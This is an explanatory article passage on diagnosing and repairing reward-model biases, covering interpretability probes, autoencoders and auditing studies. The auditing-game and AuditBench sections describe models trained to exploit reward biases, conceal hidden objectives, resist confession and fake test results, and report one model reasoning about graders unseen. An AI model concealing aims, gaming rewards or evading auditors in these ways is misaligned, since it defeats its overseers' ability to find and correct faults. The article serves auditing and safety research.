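A different kind of search looks for individual mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang) uses the reward model to steer a text generator, one token at a time, towards good answers that the reward model scores badly and bad answers that it scores well. This produces examples that are useful for retraining, but someone still has to work out what they have in common.

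### How often an explanation survives a test

When a language model is asked why a reward model preferred one answer to another, its explanation will usually sound sensible. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such explanations are right. If an explanation correctly attributes the preference to a feature of the winning answer, adding that feature to the losing answer should raise the losing answer's score, and removing it from the winning answer should lower the winning answer's score.

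GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. The team then used DPO to train smaller language models to explain scores, favouring explanations that had passed both tests over ones that had not. Their explanations passed both tests 38–48% of the time. Even 48% is modest, because an irrelevant feature would pass both tests by luck about a quarter of the time if any change in the right direction counts as a pass.

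An explanation can fail the test and still be correct, because the edit may have damaged the answer in some other way or the feature may matter in only one of the two answers. Still, more than half of these explanations lack the support a developer would want before acting on them.

From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six features that might earn undeserved reward. These include padding, restating the user's own details, and assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". They retrained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right six features.

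### Translating a reward model into a rubric

Searches for single biases leave open what the reward model values overall. A team at OpenAI tried to write this down as a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge can apply. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call their method ARGO. It looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL( reward model's P(A beats B) ‖ judge's P(A beats B), given the rubric )

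The average is over pairs of answers. The judge is a language model that reads the rubric before comparing the two answers in each pair. The divergence is zero when the judge gives the same probabilities as the reward model.

To find such a rubric, the team trains another language model to write rubrics. This model writes a batch, the judge applies each one to a set of pairs, and reinforcement learning makes rubrics with closer agreement more likely. The program then revises the instructions for the next batch based on what worked.

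The team used ARGO on two reward models that had learned from different people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubrics had a lot in common, including accuracy and following instructions, but they resolved conflicts differently:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Concrete results such as code or lists, even with minor inaccuracies; acceptance of the user's premise; a confident, affirming tone | The exact result requested, with few extras; short refusals; one focused question when something is unclear |
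| Penalised | Caution, and refusal to guess | Invented specifics, menus of options, and claims of actions the model hadn't taken |

Sodhi and colleagues warn that optimising for population A's preferences could make a model more flattering, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. But the two populations also saw different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' tastes.

For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, while rubrics trained on people's raw votes reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the votes. This is plausible, since two people often disagree about the same pair, while a reward model always gives it the same scores. However, the higher figure measures how well a rubric can describe the reward model rather than people.

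An accuracy of 76% leaves about a quarter of the pairs unexplained, and unusual preferences could easily decide some of them. A preference that decides only 1% of pairs can improve agreement by at most one percentage point, so ARGO has little chance of finding it. Wang's search is better suited to finding narrow oddities like triple spaces, and ARGO to finding broad priorities.

ARGO does not test how editing an answer changes its score, so its rubric may also name a feature that merely correlates with the one that affects the score. The rubric's criteria are best treated as hypotheses to test by editing answers and rescoring them.

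ARGO extracted rubrics from a reward model for web pages, which raters had compared for their looks. The rubrics put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model preferred the page with the stronger layout although its buttons were broken. Raters asked which page looks better have little reason to click the buttons, so the reward model may have learned exactly what their votes contained. This becomes a problem if a developer uses the model's score as the whole reward for building web pages, because the score can miss broken buttons. Sodhi and colleagues recommend adding a separate reward for function.

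### Describing the votes themselves

A strange preference in a reward model may come from the votes or from somewhere else, and finding out which requires a description of the votes. Movva and colleagues produce one without deciding in advance which features to look for.

One method turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a vector as a few active features, on these differences. The autoencoder has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another language model checks the description against 300 further pairs, and descriptions that don't fit are discarded. The embeddings come from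 a separate, general-purpose model, so the method doesn't examine the internals of a reward model or a policy.

The last step relates each feature to the votes:

log-odds that A wins = a + b × (feature difference) + c × (length difference)

The coefficient b measures how strongly the feature predicts a vote among pairs with the same difference in length.

The first two steps are useful even without votes, because they show what a dataset can measure. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content. Votes on PRISM can therefore teach a reward model a lot about refusals but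 much less about, say, whether people prefer budget or luxury travel.

Across seven datasets, people usually preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. The table shows the percentage-point change in predicted win rate with length held constant.

| Source of the votes | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
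| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

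Arena's visitors voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred them when the request was violent or illegal. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train on contradictory votes. In Arena, the strongest examples of the refusal feature were pairs where one answer rightly refused a toxic request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other abilities didn't suffer. This is strong evidence that the votes found using the feature were responsible for the unsafe preference.

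On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. For one dataset, the team also had annotators' reasons for their choices, and 60.4% of these matched at least one of the pair's four active features. Four random inactive features matched 33.3% of the reasons, which shows that broad descriptions can match by chance.

The method also can't measure correctness. Movva and colleagues removed maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

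### When the judge agrees with the reward model

An older method starts from a fixed list of features. For *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score. After training on the preference votes in HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless answers 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, while an earlier version had scored them 0.85 points lower. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

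The trained reward model still disagreed with the human vote on 26% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human vote when judging by helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human vote on 86% of those the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times.

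Many of those human votes may have been mistakes that two independently trained models detected. Many pairs were hard to tell apart, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of them. Alternatively, the two models may share a bias, perhaps from similar pretraining text. Their agreement can't show which explanation is right, and Revel and colleagues warn of circularity when language models assess other language models.

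### Whether searches can replace readers

The triple spaces are the best argument for replacing human readers with automated searches, because no amount of ordinary reading would have found them. Searches also save a lot of work. Checking ten pairs for each of Wang's 17 candidates means reading 170 pairs, while coming across one rare habit unaided can take thousands of answers.

The searches depend on language models at nearly every step. In He's experiments, language models write the first explanations, edit the answers, grade the explanations and help to select the likely biases. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly aligned with human values. They also print random examples of edited pairs so that readers can check that the edited answers are worse. These examples are a good check against false alarms, but they can't show which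 biases the search missed.

The search would miss a bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because the definition requires the judge to dislike it. Flattery is a likely example, since the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested liked it much more than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a better judge of flattery, since one of Wang's candidates was telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism.

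The judge also sees only one pair at a time, so, like a human voter, it can't penalize a feature for recurring across many responses. If it favors responses with a single storage tip or a single goblin, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the feature.

An automated search can find a real preference but describe it too narrowly. Wang's search reported quotations from officials, and a person then noticed that the reward model might favor invented details in general. Even that description may be too narrow. Every specific detail about an event that never happened is false, so the reward model might reward all specific details without distinguishing true ones from invented ones. Testing the same edit on real events, with both true and false details, would show which description is right. This affects the remedy, because a penalty on specific details would also make correct answers vaguer.

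Community Alignment's sustainability feature is a similar case. It was associated with a 34-point drop in win rate, apparently because annotators were voting against digressions. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The feature's description alone would have led readers to conclude wrongly that the annotators didn't care about the environment. In fact, 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left. The drop was still worth finding, because a reward model trained on their votes could learn to penalise sustainability where it matters.

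People also wrote the 20 topics that Wang's search covered, and afterward they removed the candidates that nobody would mind. The scores alone can't determine which candidates to remove, because a reward model and a judge can rate a feature differently without either being wrong. For example, whether a closing "Hope this helps!" is a fault worth fixing depends on what the developers want their model to be like.

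## Looking inside the model, and tests with a known answer

The methods so far use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they sometimes can't distinguish between two explanations. The cooking assistant, for example, would write the same storage tip whether it was trying to help the cook or acting on a belief about a grader. Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a network, which may differ when the same output has different causes.

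For each token, a language model calculates a long list of numbers, the token's activation, and updates it layer by layer. The last activation determines the next token or, in a reward model, the score. Three common ways to read activations differ in what they can prove:

| Method | What it reads | What it shows by itself | What it takes to show a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The direction in which activations differ between two sets of labelled examples | The network carries information about the difference | Remove the direction and see whether the output changes |
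| Sparse autoencoder | A few active features, out of thousands or millions, that together approximate the activation | Which texts activate the same feature | Strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the output changes |
| Comparison before and after tuning | Differences between two versions of a model | What changed during tuning | Repeat the tuning without the suspected reward or data |

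The third column is weaker than it may look. A reward model that has processed a whole answer almost inevitably encodes its length, so a probe can find length in the activations even if length has no effect on the score. The labels on autoencoder features are also interpretations by a person or a language model.

Comparing a model before and after tuning focuses the search on what training changed. *Diff Mining* (2026), one such method, extracts a set of tokens that characterises the tuning. According to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, it found more than a third of the biases planted in a set of models without probing for any specific one.

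### Cutting a direction out of a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used probes on five open reward models, first to find a bias and then to remove it. For length, they compared activations at the end of long and short correct answers to the same maths questions:

D = average activation of long answers − average activation of short answers

p = D, scaled to length 1

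new activation = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the old activation, and p · h measures how far it extends in the direction p. The last line removes the component of h along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

Reward models usually calculate the score as a weighted sum of the last activation, w · h + b, so the average score difference between the long and short answers is w · D. Since D lies entirely in the direction p, the cut reduces both D and the score difference to zero. The method therefore succeeds by construction on the answers that define the probe, and testing whether it has found anything general requires other answers.

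To measure the bias, the team gave each reward model a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. Length shouldn't affect how often the model chooses the correct answer. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, performed at chance when the answers had normal lengths but often chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, as Reber and colleagues also suspected of one reward model. Some of the penalty for long answers may have been justified, though, because a small language model wrote the longer versions and could have added mistakes or padding.

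Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. It also weakened the correlation between length and score on very different material. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, the DeBERTa model's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new maths questions. The average correlation, ignoring sign, fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

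The team repeated the procedure for uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, and hedging the correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the cut, each model tended to score the plain version higher when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version higher when it hadn't. The activations apparently contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty on hedging had kept it from affecting the score.

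Removing a direction can also discard information that the reward model needs. In a related test, the team added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred label tracked the answer's accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of each direction left the second model's correlation unchanged. Choosing how much to remove requires answers whose correctness is known, which developers don't have for most open-ended requests.

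### Biases that share a direction with something useful

Fein and colleagues could not remove sycophancy this way. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong suggestion | Preferred the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
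| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The DeBERTa and AllenAI models have similar figures in the first column, but probably for different reasons. The DeBERTa model also abandoned the correct answer 40% of the time when the user had suggested that answer, so almost any change to the prompt seems to upset its ranking. The AllenAI model almost never did this, so deference to the user is a much better explanation of its 58%.

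Removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but always made something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with correct ones. This is unsurprising, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. To penalise only misplaced agreement, a reward model has to use both the answer's agreement with the user and its own estimate of what is true, and subtracting one direction from every activation can't do that. The failure shows that sycophancy is not a separate quantity like length, though it may still be possible to locate.

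The same study found a weak preference for the styles of particular language models. The team measured how predictable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was to one language model compared with a panel of others. An answer that is unusually predictable to Qwen presumably sounds like Qwen. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. This agrees with Verhoeven's finding that reward models learn which chatbots people tend to prefer. However, a correlation with a good chatbot's style could partly reflect the quality of its answers, and the study has no counterfactual pairs to separate the two.

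Fein and colleagues did not tune a policy on any of these reward models, so their cuts don't show which of the biases a chatbot would learn.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

Researchers have also used model internals to help explain a behavior that nobody deliberately planted. Early training checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a method that translates activations into ordinary text.

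A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The team trains them together to minimise

average of ‖ h − reconstruction from the description of h ‖²

so that the description has to contain as much of the activation's information as possible. The trained pairs in the paper recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations.

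For one of the Russian answers, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so that word alone doesn't seem to explain the answer. In five conversations, each with a different foreign language, the descriptions named the language well before the model began to write in it.

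This led the team to look for a cause in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such faulty pairs learns to guess which foreign language an English prompt was translated from. Retraining without these pairs would test this directly, but the explanation is already convincing because the data contained exactly the behaviour in question.

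The descriptions suggested where to look in the data, and ordinary inspection then supplied the main evidence. Someone who saw only the Russian answers might instead have suspected raters with unusual tastes. The descriptions are better suited to providing leads than to serving as the main evidence, because they often contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

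Researchers can also edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 usually completes one couplet with "rabbit". The team took the description of an earlier activation, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made other changes to match. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's calculation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had captured some of what influenced the output, but not all of it.

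The same work reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reasoned during training about how its answers would be graded, without writing this down. Outputs can't provide this sort of evidence about reward-seeking. But nobody can check such a description against the model's real beliefs, and since these descriptions can include invented details, such as kings, the reasoning about graders might be invented too.

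### A model with a planted aim

The surest way to test a diagnostic method is to try it on a model whose developers already know what it learned. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an auditing game at Anthropic in which one team gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it.

The first team invented 52 biases that reward models might have. These fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it belongs there, and to Python code with unidiomatic variable names. They give lower scores to advice to see a doctor. A language model wrote documents that presented the biases as established facts, including news articles, company memos and abstracts that cited an imaginary Oxford study. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned about the biases through further training on these documents.

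The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those biases. The simulated reward model did not reward behaviours linked to the other five, but they still became much more common. This suggests that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour, because learning only 47 separate habits should have left the other five behaviours as rare as before.

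A second check used biases that the model had never encountered. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported, for instance, that reward models favor blocks of code. The user asked about a different article. After training, the model often adopted the reported preference, and did so more when the article attributed it to reward models than to people such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Højmark and colleagues later used a similar contrast to separate a grader's influence from that of other people.

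The team also trained the model to conceal its aim. One of the 52 biases gave an extremely low score to any answer admitting that flaws in the reward may have affected the model's behaviour, and the reinforcement learning included attempts to get the model to confess.

### What the four teams found

The auditors knew nothing about the invented biases. They had about a day for open-ended investigation and up to two more days to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself. This habit was one of the five behaviours that training had never rewarded. To win, a team had to attribute it to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the other biases.

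| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature active on a sentence about concerning behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as Team 1 | A list of odd behaviours, answers with a forced opening, then a feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no autoencoders | Answers with a forced opening, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
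| 4 | Conversation with the model through an API, no training data | None found | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features were active. After checking nearly 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to documents about biases in reward models. Team 1's time of 90 minutes is a little misleading, because Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after this researcher had found the answer before most of the others were awake. It is therefore the time of the fastest member of a larger group, and Team 2 is more typical of what the rest could do.

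Team 2 began by talking to the model and listing everything strange it did. The team found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, then looked at related features. One of these led to training examples in which the organisers had accidentally left hints about the model's private reasoning. When the team eventually gave the model a list of its odd behaviours, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model biases.

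Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, a technique known as prefilling. One opening imitated private notes and ended "I should remember not to mention". Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It planned to search the training data for these terms, but before it did, it found the planted documents by searching for a fictional person's name. That search worked because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names.

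Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour directly. The other teams could check this because they had received examples from the later stages of training, which contained no self-referential poems.

Access to the training data mattered most. All three successful teams relied on finding the documents about the biases, which made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million text sequences they received from the model's earlier training. Once a team had found one, the rest was easy. Team 3 had the model's weights but, like Team 4, used the model only through its outputs, and it used the data to get from a suspicion to an answer. The comparison is rough, since the teams differed in size and skill, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic.

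### What the autoencoder added

After the game, Marks and colleagues searched the same training data with a method that takes much less compute. They used a small, separate language model to find documents similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and the twentieth result was one of the planted documents. This search had no access to the audited model, so it can't have revealed any knowledge hidden in that model. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded to the sentence's topic, AI models that behave strangely, rather than to hidden knowledge.

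The autoencoder did better on other examples. When asked what wedding rings are made of, the model wrote "gold (atomic number 79)", because the fictional reward models in the planted documents give higher scores to answers with atomic numbers. Searching for text similar to such an answer usually failed to find those documents, which are about AI, not jewellery. But a feature for reward-model biases ranked 18th among a million features on that answer. The feature was also active at the start of the assistant's turn in 96 of 100 ordinary conversations, though the team checked for this only after noticing an example.

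The evidence that this knowledge causes the behaviour is less clear. Marks and colleagues strengthened and weakened features during answers with known biases. Changing the bias features had large effects, but strengthening one sometimes made the biased behaviour less likely, which the team couldn't yet explain. They also briefly tried comparing the model between training stages and steering it towards honesty, but neither method helped.

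The autoencoder's training data also included the planted documents, an advantage it would lack in an ordinary investigation. An aim that arose naturally might never be written down in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave an automated investigator natural language descriptions of the same model's activations, and it found the root cause more often than investigators with other tools did. It could succeed even when neither the investigator nor the autoencoder had access to the data that produced the aim.

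### When the model keeps its secret better

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built an open version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the original documents. They replaced the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of answers in which one answer exploited more of the biases than the other. The new model also learned to exploit biases that the pairs didn't cover.

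But the Llama version was much better at concealment. In the original study, when the team asked the model to continue a plain sentence about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information about the biases. Asking it to write the user's side of a conversation worked 1.2% of the time. Both techniques essentially stopped working on the Llama version after it had learned to resist questioning. The weakness that helped Team 3 may therefore have been specific to one model and its fairly short training in secrecy.

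The replication team then examined a public autoencoder trained without the planted documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn also became active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it inserted a country's population, recommended a film or encouraged someone to vote. The same feature was active on the documents about the imaginary Oxford study.

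In the original Llama model, this feature responds mainly to chemistry, technology and other scientific content, including machine learning, so the label "reward-model bias" may not fit. That could explain why the feature is active on passages about populations and a study of AI, but it doesn't so easily explain the activity on passages about films and voting. Tuning may have given an existing feature a new use, or the feature may respond to something broader that all these passages share. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

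### Fifty-six models with something to find

Results from one model can depend on accidents, as the reused names show. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 14 behaviours, planted in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are conspicuous, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly cheerful. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

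The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to each model and use one other tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | Uses activations | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied text beginnings for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
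| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied prefilled answers | No | 51.6% |
| None, only conversation | No | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, another language model wrote the varied inputs. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than conversation alone, partly because the investigator rarely used them well. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations where it could have.

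Whether looking at a model's internals helped depended on how the team had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Someone who tested these tools on only one kind of model could have concluded either that they help or that they hurt.

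An autoencoder helped most with a model that had learned to criticise proposed AI regulation. Using conversation alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With an autoencoder, the investigator noticed features for regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded 8 times. But the investigator succeeded 15 times with varied text beginnings and 15 times with varied prefilled answers, neither of which required access to the model's activations.

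Good evidence also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Another model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made diagnosis worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator spent its time on those.

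Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and the *AuditBench* team expects more capable investigators to use the tools better. The scoring is lenient in that it does not penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, but a developer acting on the result would need to know which guess to believe.

### How much planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues note in *AuditBench*. A habit learned from tens of thousands of votes, mixed with many other changes, might not leave such a clear trace. The auditing game is easier still because its documents explain what the reward favours, whereas OpenAI's training data had no document explaining that a reward favoured goblins.

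In another way, the tests are harder than an ordinary diagnosis because their models have learned to hide something, whereas nobody trained ChatGPT to deny mentioning goblins. The *AuditBench* behaviours closest to a visible habit are flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with the user. The investigator reliably found these through conversation alone, so the low average success rates are weak evidence of how hard it is to recognise a conspicuous habit.

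An *AuditBench* investigator has to name a behaviour, and can succeed without knowing its cause. Investigators in the auditing game also had to find the cause, but there it was an aim together with a set of written facts. Neither tests the most common diagnosis, in which someone sees a habit and has to identify the feature that a reward model scored. In a suitable benchmark, researchers would plant a known bias in a reward model, tune a policy on it, and ask investigators to identify the bias from the policy.

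### A turn towards practical investigations

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer prioritize a complete account of a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

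One reason is that outputs are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who read only what a model writes will have less evidence about why it acts as it does.

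Another reason to look inside a model is that people want explanations after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's team has recently put much of its effort into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including cases where Claude models attacked real computer systems. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its situation drove the decision. The team already monitors models in production with tools that turn activations into text, but it does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

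## Repair as a test of the diagnosis

A diagnosis predicts what a repair will do. If the storage tips in the cooking assistant's recipes come from a bonus of 0.3 in the reward, deleting the bonus and repeating the preference tuning should reduce the share of recipes with tips from 17% to about 1%. If the assistant had instead learned the tips from fine-tuning examples before preference tuning, deleting the bonus would change little.

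This prediction holds only if the developers restart from the model as it was before preference tuning. If they continue from the tuned model, that model becomes the starting point in the ideal formula. Without the bonus, the formula multiplies the odds of a tip by exp(0) = 1, so the tips stay at 17%. A habit that persists after this kind of repair is therefore not evidence against the diagnosis.

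### Removing a cause or hiding a symptom

To deal with the goblins, OpenAI changed the reward and the data for later models, but only the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. An instruction in the prompt can work on a habit from any source, so its success is not evidence for any particular cause. It is also easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command for launching Codex that lets the creatures "run free" again.

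| Repair | What it shows if the habit disappears | What else could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt, or a filter on the outputs | The model can follow the instruction, or the filter works | The instruction or filter is too weak |
| Remove the suspected reward and retrain | The habit probably depended on that reward | Another reward or the data also supports the habit |
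| Remove the suspected examples and retrain | The habit probably depended on those examples | A reward or other examples also support it |
| Add a penalty and retrain | The model can manage without the habit | The penalty is too weak, or the model can't do better |

A penalty can suppress a habit whatever caused it. ArtifactReward's success with Janus-Pro, for example, doesn't show that the earlier rewards had favoured extra limbs. Retraining a reward model on counterfactual pairs, or removing a direction from its activations, changes only the scores it gives. Someone still has to optimise against the corrected scores to learn what happens to the habit.

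### Two features that move together

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for corrections that redirect optimisation from one undesirable feature to a correlated one.

Suppose the cooking assistant's recipes are either long or short, and either hedged ("30 to 40 minutes, depending on your oven") or confident ("35 minutes"). Before tuning, 40% are long and hedged, 40% are short and confident, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The reward adds 0.2 for a long recipe and 0.1 for a confident one, and β is 0.1. The developers find the recipes too long, delete the length bonus and tune again from the same starting model.

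| | Before tuning | Tuned with both bonuses | Tuned without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long recipes | 50% | 81% | 36% |
| Confident recipes | 50% | 50% | 73% |

With both bonuses, the share of confident recipes stays at 50% because long recipes usually hedge, so nobody would suspect that the reward favours confidence. Removing the length bonus lets the confidence bonus take full effect. Recipes even become shorter than before tuning, and an observer might wrongly infer a penalty on length. If 30% of confident recipes and 10% of hedged ones fail in the kitchen, removing the length bonus raises the failure rate from 20% to 25%.

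Someone inspecting the reward model would find nothing wrong, because the length bonus is gone and the confidence bonus is still 0.1. The result also depends on the starting model. If length and confidence were unrelated before tuning, with each combination at 25%, the share of confident recipes would be 73% both with and without the length bonus.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test outputs can reliably tell a successful repair from a substitution, or from an overcorrection that lowers quality without shifting another undesirable feature. This holds even if the true quality of every test output is known. Like the recipe example, their proof keeps the reward, the repair and the test data the same and changes only how features correlate in the starting model. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to compare the outputs of models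 tuned with and without the repair, and measure the other features as well as quality.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, the team tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with the reward model that Wang's search had found to favor triple spaces. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

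| | Before tuning | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

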